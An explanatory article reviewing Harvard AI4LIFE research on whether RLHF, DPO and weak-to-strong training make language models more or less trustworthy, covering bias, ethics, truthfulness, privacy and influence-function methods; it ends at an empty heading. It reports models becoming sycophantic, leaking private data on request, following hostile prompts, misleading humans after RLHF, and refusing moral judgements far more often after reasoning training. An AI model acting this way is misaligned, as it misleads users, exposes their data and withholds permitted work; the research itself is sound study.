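# AI4LIFE's research on how alignment training affects the trustworthiness of language models

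## The two studies and the training they examine

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to behave like an assistant. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) attributes much of the success of models like ChatGPT to this method. If the training works, people like the model's answers better, but it may not make the model less biased, more truthful or more careful with private data.

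Two studies from AI4LIFE, a research group at Harvard University, examine how alignment training affects the trustworthiness of language models. Himabindu Lakkaraju, who leads the group, holds appointments in Harvard's business school and computer science department. Lakkaraju works on the interpretability, fairness, privacy and robustness of AI models, and in 2020 co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, which helps newcomers enter the field.

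The first study compares the same models before and after RLHF. Li and colleagues posted it as a preprint in April 2024 and gave an oral presentation of it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The preprint covered five models from a single family, Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The conference version drops the smallest ones and adds Llama-7B, from a different family. Some conclusions also changed. For example, DPO, one of the two training algorithms, reduced the leakage of private data in the preprint but increased it in the conference version.

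In the second study, *Generalizing Trust* (2026), Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether the strong model ends up fair, robust and private. The preprint dates from 31 December 2024, with Martin Pawelczyk as first author and Lillian Sun as second. The team presented the work at several workshops at ICML 2025, another large machine learning conference, including one on research at small scale. The paper came out in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, the main conference on language processing, with Sun as first author.

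The second study belongs beside the first because it addresses a similar worry, though it involves no human preferences or RLHF. In high-stakes fields, a developer may lack reliable labels and have to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model could then learn the task without the properties that make it safe to use.

### What the studies mean by trustworthiness

Li and colleagues define trustworthiness as the extent to which a model's outputs are "reliable, safe, and ethically aligned". This definition can't be measured directly, so both teams divide trustworthiness into separate properties, test each one, and never add the scores together. A model can therefore improve on one property and get worse on another, with no overall score for judging whether it has become "more trustworthy".

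Most of the tests come from a benchmark suite that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DecodingTrust*. They focused on the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and organised the suite under eight headings. The table compares these headings with the properties that the two Harvard studies cover.

| Property | What the tests look for | DecodingTrust | RLHF study | Weak-to-strong study |
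|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude or harmful text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stereotype bias | Agreement with stereotypes about groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machine ethics | Failure to recognise wrong actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Unequal predictions for different groups | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Errors on inputs that someone altered to mislead | Yes | No | Yes |
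| Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness | Errors on inputs unlike the training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Errors after misleading examples in the prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Truthfulness | Choice of false answers over true ones | No | Yes | No |

Trustworthiness can also be defined by other lists of properties. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a retrospective on six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, counts DecodingTrust among the first holistic evaluations of proprietary models. It also describes a later benchmark, TrustLLM, whose headings include truthfulness, transparency and accountability. The choice of properties is partly a matter of convention, and a study's conclusions about RLHF depend on which ones it measures.

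The two Harvard studies overlap only on privacy, which they measure differently. In the first, a user tells the model a piece of personal information, says that it is private, and then asks for it. In the second, the researchers fine-tune a model on real emails and check how much of the text it reproduces. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other. The studies' measures of "bias" and "fairness" also differ. The first study counts how often a model agrees with a stereotype, while the second compares how often a model predicts a high income for men and for women.

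In DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues ran many of their tests twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 with the ordinary prompts but worse with the hostile ones, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. If so, training a model to do what people ask can make it less trustworthy in some situations, which makes the effect of RLHF on trustworthiness harder to judge by intuition.

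They also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce much less toxic text than GPT-3, an older model without RLHF. RLHF may have contributed to this, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ in many other ways. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model before and after RLHF.

### Why preference data might not help

Li and colleagues train their models on Anthropic HH (helpfulness and harmlessness), a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Each entry contains a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, followed by two possible replies. A human annotator preferred one reply ("chosen") to the other ("rejected"). The study uses a subset of about 100,000 entries, for which a language model wrote the replies.

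In one entry, the user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store. In the chosen reply, the assistant says it isn't familiar with stealing from shops. In the rejected reply, it recommends night, to avoid the security cameras. Training on this pair gives a model a fairly clear signal about theft, but none about whether to repeat a phone number shared in confidence or agree with a false statement.

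Li and colleagues point out that the popular open preference datasets are general-purpose, and that the people who built them did not explicitly consider trustworthiness. This is the basic reason to doubt that RLHF will improve it across the board. Annotators compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Harmless replies tend to be less toxic and less likely to assist with wrongdoing, so Li and colleagues expected machine ethics to gain the most. Stereotypes, truthfulness and privacy affected the data only where they happened to influence an annotator's choice.

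Two features of the data could make a model less trustworthy. First, a chosen reply only has to be better than the one it is paired with, so it can still be rude or wrong. Second, helpfulness can conflict with the other properties. An assistant that agrees with the user and hands over whatever the user requests may seem helpful, but the bias and privacy tests penalise these habits. According to Li and colleagues, the paper that introduced Anthropic HH already reported undesired behaviour after RLHF on general-purpose data, and later work found that such models tend to express stronger political views and racial biases.

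### How RLHF works

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer takes the chosen replies alone and trains the model to imitate them, by minimising the average over the dataset of

loss = −log π(chosen | prompt)

Here π(chosen | prompt) is the probability that the model would write exactly the chosen reply to the prompt. The loss falls as this probability rises. SFT doesn't use the rejected replies, so the model can't learn at this stage what made the chosen reply better. If the chosen reply contains an insult or a falsehood, SFT teaches the model to copy that too.

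Next comes the reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. The developer trains it on the pairs with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The formula turns two rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the first reply:

P(chosen preferred) = exp(r_chosen) / [exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)]

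loss = −log P(chosen preferred)

Suppose the chosen reply gets a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1. Then P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, P would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training raises the chosen reply's reward relative to the rejected one's. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. The reward model is therefore trained to compare replies, and no fixed point on its scale marks where a reply becomes acceptable.

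Li and colleagues used a publicly available reward model with about 6 billion parameters, which its developers had fine-tuned on the same subset of Anthropic HH. On pairs outside its training data, its ranking of the two replies matches the annotators' 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it approximates human judgement only roughly.

The language model then trains against this reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes replies to prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model so as to raise the average of

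r(prompt, reply) − β · log[π(reply | prompt) / π_SFT(reply | prompt)]

The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, whose probabilities are written π_SFT. Averaged over the model's own replies, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty, and Li and colleagues use 0.05. Suppose training has made each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 100-token reply 10% more probable than it was under the SFT model. The log ratio is then 100 × log 1.1, about 9.5, and the penalty is 0.05 × 9.5, about 0.48. The change improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than that. Without such a penalty, the model could start producing strange text that happens to score well. The full objective has one more term, with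 weight γ, which rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text and so protects its general command of language.

The penalty keeps the model close to its state after SFT rather than to the original model. If SFT has already made the model more biased, the penalty discourages changes that would undo this. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues use this to explain why models score similarly after PPO and after SFT alone.

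Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a shortcut. It dispenses with the separate reward model and with the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model directly on the stored pairs. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen | prompt) / π_SFT(chosen | prompt)] − β · log[π(rejected | prompt) / π_SFT(rejected | prompt)] )

The first log ratio measures how much more probable the chosen reply has become since SFT, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. The loss scales both by β and subtracts the second from the first. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the loss. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with β times the log ratio in place of the reward, so the language model in effect serves as its own reward model.

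At the start of DPO the model is identical to the SFT model, so both log ratios are zero, σ gives 50% and the loss is 0.69. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the difference inside σ is 0.14, so σ gives 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach the 73% of the earlier example, the difference has to be 1. In a pair of 100-token replies, this requires each token of the chosen reply to become about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected reply about 5% less. DPO too works only with relative judgements, so the loss can fall even while the chosen reply becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected reply falls proportionally more.

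Li and colleagues count both PPO and DPO as forms of RLHF, although DPO involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense. They apply each method separately to the same SFT model, and score every model before any of this training, after SFT, after PPO and after DPO. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether RLHF changes trustworthiness, because the starting model and the tests stay the same. To find out where the changes come from, they then use data attribution, which estimates how much individual training examples contributed to the changes at each stage. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the approximations used to compute them. In a transfer experiment, Sun and colleagues test whether a strong model picks up fairness, robustness and privacy when trained on labels from a weaker one.

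## Tests of models before and after RLHF

Li and colleagues ran their experiment on four open models: Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B (the numbers are parameters in billions). The three Pythia models share a design and a training procedure and differ mainly in size. The researchers didn't use models smaller than 1.4 billion parameters because those didn't consistently follow the answer formats the tests need.

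Li and colleagues tested each model in four versions (original, SFT, PPO and DPO). They used five runs for each score, and the error bars are the standard deviations. For bias, ethics and truthfulness, they reduced the randomness of the model's output almost to zero, so repeated runs of one model should give nearly the same answers. If the five runs repeated only the testing, the error bars don't measure how much the scores would change if the models were retrained.

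The table gives the average change over all four models and both algorithms, relative to the original models.

| Property | Prompts | Score | Average change | Stage with the most effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | About 2,400 unfinished sentences | Highest toxicity among five continuations | None beyond the margin of error | Slight rise with SFT, then a fall with PPO or DPO |
| Stereotype bias | 1,152 stereotyped statements | Share of "Yes" answers | Up 150% (worse) | SFT |
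| Machine ethics | 983 wrong actions | Share of "No" answers | Down 31% (better) | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Truthfulness | 817 questions | Share of correct choices | Down 25% (worse) | SFT |
| Privacy | 1,800 requests for personal data | Share of replies that reveal the data | Up 12% (worse) | PPO and DPO |

### The five tests

In the toxicity test, the model continues each unfinished sentence five times, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scores each continuation from 0 to 1. The test averages the highest score for each sentence, so it measures how toxic the model gets at its worst, which can differ a lot from how it usually writes. About half of the sentences tend to draw toxic continuations, and the rest are innocuous. Li and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, telling the model either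 to align with human morals or to be rude and toxic. RLHF made little difference to toxicity for either kind of sentence under either system prompt.

In the preprint, PPO raised Pythia-2.8B's score on the difficult sentences from 0.48 to 0.62, while DPO lowered it to 0.40. Neither effect is clear in the conference version, so the toxicity result seems to depend on details of how the researchers trained the models. Such details can matter a great deal. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined another ICLR 2025 study of RLHF and found that its result depended on flaws in the training setup. The result reversed in the one experiment that they corrected and re-ran.

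The bias test uses statements about 24 demographic groups and 16 topics, with three wordings of each. The prompt presents a statement, asks whether the model agrees, and ends with the words "Between Yes and No, I choose", which the model must continue. The share of "Yes" answers rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8. Li and colleagues also saw an increase under the hostile system prompt.

The ethics test has the same format. The prompt describes an action, such as looking at another student's paper during an exam, and asks whether it is morally wrong. All 983 actions are wrong, so every "No" is an error. The original models missed 56.8% of the wrong actions on average. The average error rate fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

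The percentages in the table are relative changes. The share of wrong actions that the models missed fell by 18.5 percentage points after PPO, or 33% of its starting value, and by 16.5 points after DPO, or 29%. The reported 31% is the average of these two relative drops. The same change can be described as a relative gain of roughly 40% in the share of wrong actions that the models recognised, which rose from 43.2% to about 61%. The trained models still miss nearly four wrong actions in ten. The 150% rise in bias is also relative, and could be produced by an increase from 0.33 to 0.83, for example.

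For truthfulness, the model sees a question with four or five possible answers and has to repeat the correct one. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around falsehoods that people commonly believe. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%. The preprint has exact scores for two of the four models:

| Model | Original | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
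| Pythia-6.9B | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

The original models were therefore only moderately better than guessing, and SFT and PPO brought the larger one down to about chance. The smaller one fell well below chance, which a simple loss of knowledge can't explain. It may have started choosing the popular falsehoods more often, or it may have stopped repeating any of the listed answers, which also counts as a failure. In the conference version, the original models repeated one of the options between 92% and 100% of the time, but Li and colleagues don't give this figure for the trained models. A model that has learned to chat might well answer in its own words. The reply in their published example is also hard to score, because it has the number of the correct option followed by the text of a false one. Some of the measured loss of truthfulness could therefore be due to changes in how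 the models format their answers.

In the privacy test, the system prompt tells the model to keep one type of information, such as phone numbers, private. The user then lists several people's numbers and asks for one of them. Li and colleagues used 18 types of information and 100 examples of each. They think leakage rose because the preference data makes a model more likely to comply with the latest request, without teaching it why privacy matters.

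A model can only leak a number if it can find the right one in the prompt and copy it. In the preprint by Li and colleagues, the original Pythia model with 160 million parameters leaked 10% of the items, while the one with 6.9 billion leaked 92%, probably because the small model failed to follow the request. An increase after RLHF could likewise mean that the model has become better at answering questions, rather than worse at protecting privacy. The researchers could have separated these explanations by making the same requests without the privacy instruction. If a model gives the number 95% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction has little effect, whatever the model's general ability.

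### Would a habit of saying "Yes" produce the same results?

The prompts for bias and ethics both end by asking for "Yes" or "No". "Yes" counts as biased in the bias test and as correct in the ethics test, so a model that said "Yes" more often, whatever the question, would look both more biased and more ethical, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found. They didn't raise this possible explanation, which is an inference from their published prompts.

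Suppose a model ignores the content of the prompt and says "Yes" with probability *y*. Its bias score is then *y*, and it misses a share 1 − *y* of the wrong actions. If training raised *y* from 0.4 to 0.8, the bias score would double and the share of wrong actions missed would fall from 60% to 20%. The actual improvement on the ethics test was smaller, so the same values of *y* can't explain both results. A tendency to say "Yes" could still affect both tests if it were stronger with one prompt than with the other.

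Li and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with the user. They suggest that the helpfulness part of the preference data rewards agreement, so the trained model endorses whatever statement the user presents. This explanation fits the bias result well, but the ethics result less well. In their published example, the user describes looking at another student's exam in the first person. A sycophantic model would presumably excuse the cheating, which the test would count as an error. Sycophancy could therefore make the ethics score worse, so the improvement needs a separate explanation. Li and colleagues propose that ethics improved because it is the property closest to what the preference data rewards.

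The table uses the preprint's more detailed results to show how often two of the models preferred "Yes" in each test, under the system prompt that instructed them to follow human morals. The ethics figures are 100% minus the share of wrong actions that the model missed.

| Model and test | Original | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, stereotypes | 25% | 91% | 100% | 75% |
| Pythia-2.8B, wrong actions | 3% | 52% | 79% | 2% |
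| Pythia-6.9B, stereotypes | 38% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Pythia-6.9B, wrong actions | 62% | 79% | 80% | 46% |

With SFT and PPO, "Yes" became more common in both tests, as the yes-saying account predicts. After PPO, both models agreed with all 1,152 stereotypes, which looks more like a fixed answer than a set of opinions. DPO made the models agree with far more stereotypes but condemn fewer wrong actions. A general habit of saying "Yes" can't explain both changes. Sycophancy could, if the models were endorsing the user's statements and excusing the user's conduct.

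DPO did improve the ethics scores in the conference version, which weakens this evidence against yes-saying. Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer in the preprint, while in the conference version they classified the text that the model wrote.

A good score on these tests can mean little. Before any RLHF, the smallest model in the preprint, with 70 million parameters, missed only 0.1% of the wrong actions, compared with 38% for the model with 6.9 billion. It also agreed with none of the stereotypes, but it got just 4% of the TruthfulQA questions right. It most likely gave the same answer to every prompt of a given form.

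Later work on newer models confirms that such habits exist, though often in the opposite direction. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five chat models classification questions about legal texts, sometimes with two named options and sometimes as a yes/no question. In English, the models chose an option between 31% and 203% more often when choosing it meant answering "No" than when it was named. When Braun asked whether the models *disagreed*, so that "No" meant agreement, four of the five still leaned towards "No". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models are strongly biased towards "Yes" and others towards "No".

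Fine-tuning can create these habits. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards "No" in moral dilemmas, and so reversed their advice when the question was reworded. After comparing models with and without fine-tuning, the paper concluded that the bias probably comes from training models to be chatbots. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the effect ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in the four models, compared with 4.6 points in people. These results make it plausible that SFT on Anthropic HH shifted the yes/no habits of Pythia and Llama-7B, though they don't show that the shift would be towards "Yes".

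Moral tests in other formats have similar problems. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up.

The obvious check is to include actions that are not wrong. If the trained models say "Yes" to 61% of the wrong actions and 61% of the innocent ones, they can't tell the two apart. If they say "Yes" to only 20% of the innocent ones, they have some moral discernment. Comparing the gap between the two rates before and after RLHF would show whether the training improved that discernment. The bias test needs a similar control, such as asking whether the model disagrees with each statement.

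Without that check, the ethics result can't show that current alignment techniques are "particularly effective at instilling ethical behavior", which is how *AI Alignment*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of the study for business leaders, describes them. The test measures whether a model labels an action as wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish this from giving replies that seem ethical, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

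### Larger and newer models

All four models are small by current standards. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger ones, because the DecodingTrust results suggest that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy on the properties that RLHF made worse. The Harvard Business School AI Institute presents this expectation as something the research indicated. Li and colleagues' argument is weak, because a large model may be no more trustworthy than a small one and still respond differently to RLHF. Where a small model learns only to agree, a larger one trained on the same data may have a better chance of learning when agreement is appropriate. Only testing larger models before and after RLHF could show whether the trends hold for them.

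*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) offers some indirect evidence. This audit compared instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to follow requests, with versions trained further to reason step by step. It covered 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the newer Qwen and Llama families, and took prompts from several of the sources Li and colleagues used. The further training was SFT on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one. None of this is RLHF on general human preferences, so the audit can't confirm or refute the earlier results, but it does test whether well-behaved models stay that way when developers train them for something else.

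| Measure, under ordinary prompts | Instruction-tuned | SFT on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Accuracy on ethics | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals on ethics | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The instruction-tuned models gave stereotyped responses about 5% of the time, whereas the models that Li and colleagues trained agreed with over 80% of the stereotypes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Kini and colleagues had another language model judge the responses, while Li and colleagues counted "Yes" answers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that teaching a model to be an assistant doesn't inevitably produce the extreme agreement seen in the earlier study. The audit has no scores on this test from before instruction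 tuning, so it can't show whether that training made the models less biased or they were unbiased to begin with.

Toxicity more than doubled after SFT on reasoning. It stayed at about 41% even when the system prompt prohibited toxic text, while the same instruction reduced the instruction-tuned models' toxicity to 13.5%. Distillation barely changed toxicity but doubled the rate of stereotyped responses. The damage evidently depends on the kind of training, and a single test would have missed much of it. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, though, because each column averages a different set of three to five models.

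The audit's ethics test avoids the main problem with the earlier one, because a model that always gives the same answer can't score well. The test includes both wrong and innocent actions, and the model has to label each "wrong" or "not wrong". Even the instruction-tuned models reached only 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, which is further reason to doubt that the smaller and older Pythia models' answers reflected much moral judgement.

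Accuracy on moral judgements fell to 26% after SFT, while refusals rose from 0.5% to 83%, so most of the drop may come from models declining to give a verdict rather than judging wrongly. The exact split is unclear because the two rates add up to more than 100%, so some replies must count towards both or the rates must have different denominators.

Kini and colleagues' privacy tests come close to the control that the earlier study lacked. When the researchers asked for a person's details without telling the models to protect them, the instruction-tuned models revealed the details 86% of the time. After three examples of how to refuse such requests, the rate fell to 22%, so these models could withhold information they were able to find. After the same examples, the models with SFT on reasoning still revealed the details 83% of the time, and the distilled models 5%.

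## Which training data and stages cause the changes

The benchmark results show the stage at which each score changed, but not which of the roughly 100,000 training examples changed it. Measuring an example's effect directly would mean removing it, retraining the model and testing it again. Doing this for every example would require far too much computation with models of this size. Li and colleagues instead use an influence function to estimate each example's effect without retraining.

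### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The estimate relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. For a training example z and a test example z′, the formula is

influence(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

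Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) are the gradients on the two examples. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) gives the shift in the weights when z counts for more, and multiplying by ∇L(z′) converts that shift into a change in the test loss.

If a model has a single weight, a gradient of 3 on the training example, a gradient of 2 on the test example, and a curvature of 6, the influence is −2 × 3 / 6 = −1. It is negative, so counting the training example more heavily would lower the test loss. Both examples move the weight in the same direction, so learning one helps with the other. If the gradients had opposite signs, learning one would make the other worse.

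For Pythia-6.9B, H has a row and a column for each of 6.9 billion weights. That makes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Li and colleagues therefore use an approximation that Kwon, Wu and colleagues introduced in *DataInf* (2023). It treats each layer separately, replaces the second derivatives with products of ordinary gradients, and adds a small constant λ so that the matrix has an inverse. The main shortcut comes next. Instead of averaging the examples' matrices and inverting the average, DataInf inverts each example's matrix and averages the inverses. Each of these inverses has a simple formula, so the calculation for a layer needs only dot products of gradients:

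influence(k) ≈ (1/λ) × [ average over i of (v·gᵢ)(gᵢ·gₖ) / (λ + |gᵢ|²) − v·gₖ ]

In this formula, gₖ is the gradient of training example k, v is the average gradient over the test examples, and i runs over the whole training set. The last term measures whether example k pushes the weights in the same direction as the test examples. The preceding average discounts directions in which much of the training data already pushes the weights.

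Swapping the order of averaging and inverting introduces an error. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, but the inverses of 1 and 3 average 0.67. Kwon and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so DataInf suits models with few trainable parameters. They tested it on RoBERTa-large, which is small enough that they could invert the layer matrices exactly, and DataInf came closer to the exact values than two other methods.

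### Adapting the method to RLHF

Li and colleagues had trained every weight in their models, which makes DataInf's error bound very loose. They therefore converted the models to the form used in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each layer. For each layer, they took the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning and kept only its four strongest components. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with about 33,000. The conversion reduces DataInf's error but discards part of what the training changed, so the scores apply to a compressed copy of each model. Li and colleagues don't report how much of the change remains.

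They also adapted the method to work with pairs of replies. Each test example pairs the replies the model wrote before and after the training step under study. (The paper puts the "before" reply in the chosen position, probably by mistake, since its reading of the scores makes sense only if the "after" reply is the chosen one.) The two replies can differ in tone, length and format as well as in trustworthiness. A training example that has nothing to do with stereotypes might therefore get a high score for bias because it teaches the model to chat. This is a serious concern because *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on pretraining data, cites earlier evidence that their signals mostly follow the surface structure of text.

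The last change was to the loss. Li and colleagues use the language model's training losses for SFT and DPO. For PPO they use the reward model's loss, because the language model learns from replies it writes itself. The PPO scores therefore estimate how the stored pairs shaped the reward model, and leave out the effects of the reinforcement learning.

### What the scores show

To get a contribution score, Li and colleagues divide each example's influence by the largest absolute influence in the dataset, reverse the sign, and average over all the examples. The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the data, on average, pushed the model in the direction of the observed change, whether good or bad. For ethics this means improvement, and for privacy it means more leakage. These are the scores for Pythia-6.9B:

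| Property | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Stereotype bias | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Machine ethics | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Truthfulness | 0.021 | −0.017 | 0.025 |
| Privacy | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.124 |

Li and colleagues argue that the scores agree with the benchmark results, which helps validate the method. The scores agree for bias, where SFT had the most effect, and for privacy, where PPO and DPO had the most. They agree poorly for truthfulness, because SFT caused most of the decline but has a slightly lower score than DPO.

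Even good agreement would be weak evidence. Training data should usually push a model towards the replies it gives after that training step, so mostly positive scores are unsurprising. The sizes of the scores also can't be compared directly, because each calculation divides by its own largest influence. If a typical example has an influence of 1 and the largest is 10, the score is about 0.1. If a single outlier reaches 100, the score drops to about 0.01, although the data's total effect has hardly changed. The rise in the privacy score from 0.040 to 0.124 therefore doesn't show that the data had three times the effect under DPO. Li and colleagues note that a low or negative score usually means a few examples account for most of the change, so the −0.017 for truthfulness under PPO needn't mean that the data protected truthfulness.

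Li and colleagues also looked up scores for individual examples. In one, the user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen reply begins, "Some stereotypes are well-founded, others are not." In another, the user asks how to steal an identity. The chosen reply recommends malware, while the rejected one asks how the user plans to do it. This second example has negative ethics scores, as expected, because it works against the overall improvement in ethics. Both examples show that annotators sometimes preferred a harmful reply. But Li and colleagues picked the examples by hand before checking their scores, so the results don't show that the method can find harmful data by itself.

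### How far to trust the estimates

The theory behind DataInf gives no guarantees for deep networks, because the definition that Kwon and colleagues start from assumes a loss that is strongly convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's weights, and a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. Li and colleagues defend their use of DataInf partly on the grounds that their three losses are all convex, but these are convex only in quantities that the network computes, such as the difference between two rewards. The scores also describe a small change to the finished model, whereas training passed through many earlier versions. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that influential examples remain influential throughout.

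Studies elsewhere have found mixed evidence that the estimates work. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly across various tasks, and suggested that earlier successes owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate calculation. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a retraining test on Pythia-160M, a small relative of the models in the Harvard study. Removing up to 10% of the training data, chosen for its estimated influence on toxicity, reduced toxicity by at most 10%. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) calls the approach promising for filtering noisy preference data before training a reward model.

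Li and colleagues propose the same use, removing the most damaging examples, but they didn't retrain a model to see whether it helps. They could have tested the method directly by retraining one model without the highest-scoring examples and another without an equal number of random ones.

### Toxic replies and narrower outputs

Li and colleagues explain the toxicity results without using influence estimates. They ran Perspective API, the detector from the toxicity test, on the training data, and it rated 5.7% of the chosen replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic (above 0.5). On their account, SFT teaches some toxicity because the model is trained on the chosen replies, while PPO and DPO steer it away from the rejected replies, which are more toxic on average. This fits the slight rise and fall in the benchmark scores. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because SFT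 should raise toxicity only if the chosen replies are more toxic than what the model would otherwise write, and they don't make that comparison.

Li and colleagues' second explanation for the loss of trustworthiness is that RLHF narrows the range of text a model produces. They measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next token. When Pythia-6.9B continued the sentences from the toxicity test, its perplexity on its own text fell from 6.55 to 6.08 after SFT, and then to 5.92 with PPO or 6.02 with DPO. The other three models also became more predictable. They think this greater determinism worsens the effects of unsuitable training data.

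Narrowing probably explains little of the change. The tests of bias, ethics and truthfulness used almost no randomness, so making the most probable answer even more probable wouldn't change the score. Narrowing could matter for toxicity and privacy, where the researchers allowed more randomness, but toxicity barely changed.

### Changing the data and retraining

In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) varied the preference data and retrained. They started with 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic HH and added 0, 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs. In each privacy pair, the chosen reply withholds an invented identifier and the rejected one reveals it. They ran DPO for 100 steps on two of Google's small Gemma models, repeating each run with five random seeds for the 270-million-parameter model and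 three for the 2-billion-parameter model.

The researchers tested privacy by giving each model the visible part of an identifier and measuring the average log-probability per token of the hidden part. In the smaller model, this average fell from −7.95 with no privacy pairs to −10.64 with the most pairs, which corresponds to a drop in per-token probability from about one in 2,800 to one in 42,000. In the larger model, it fell from −7.35 to −31.91. Helpfulness hardly changed. The smaller model became slightly worse at ranking harmless replies above harmful ones, with accuracy falling from 46.1% to 42.7%, but the larger model showed no steady decline.

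The experiment shows that changing the preference data can change a privacy measure even when the algorithm stays the same. The test was an easy one, though, because it used the same identifiers that the privacy pairs had trained the models to withhold. The models trained without privacy pairs had never seen these identifiers, so they could not have memorised them. DPO made the models less likely to output these particular strings, but this doesn't show that they learned to protect private information in general.

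Yang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which pairs the larger model was trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.80 without privacy pairs and about 0.6 with them. But with the most privacy data, the ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were as easy to detect as before, at about 0.81. These tests don't cover leaks from the conversation itself, which Li and colleagues measured.

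### Stages in newer models

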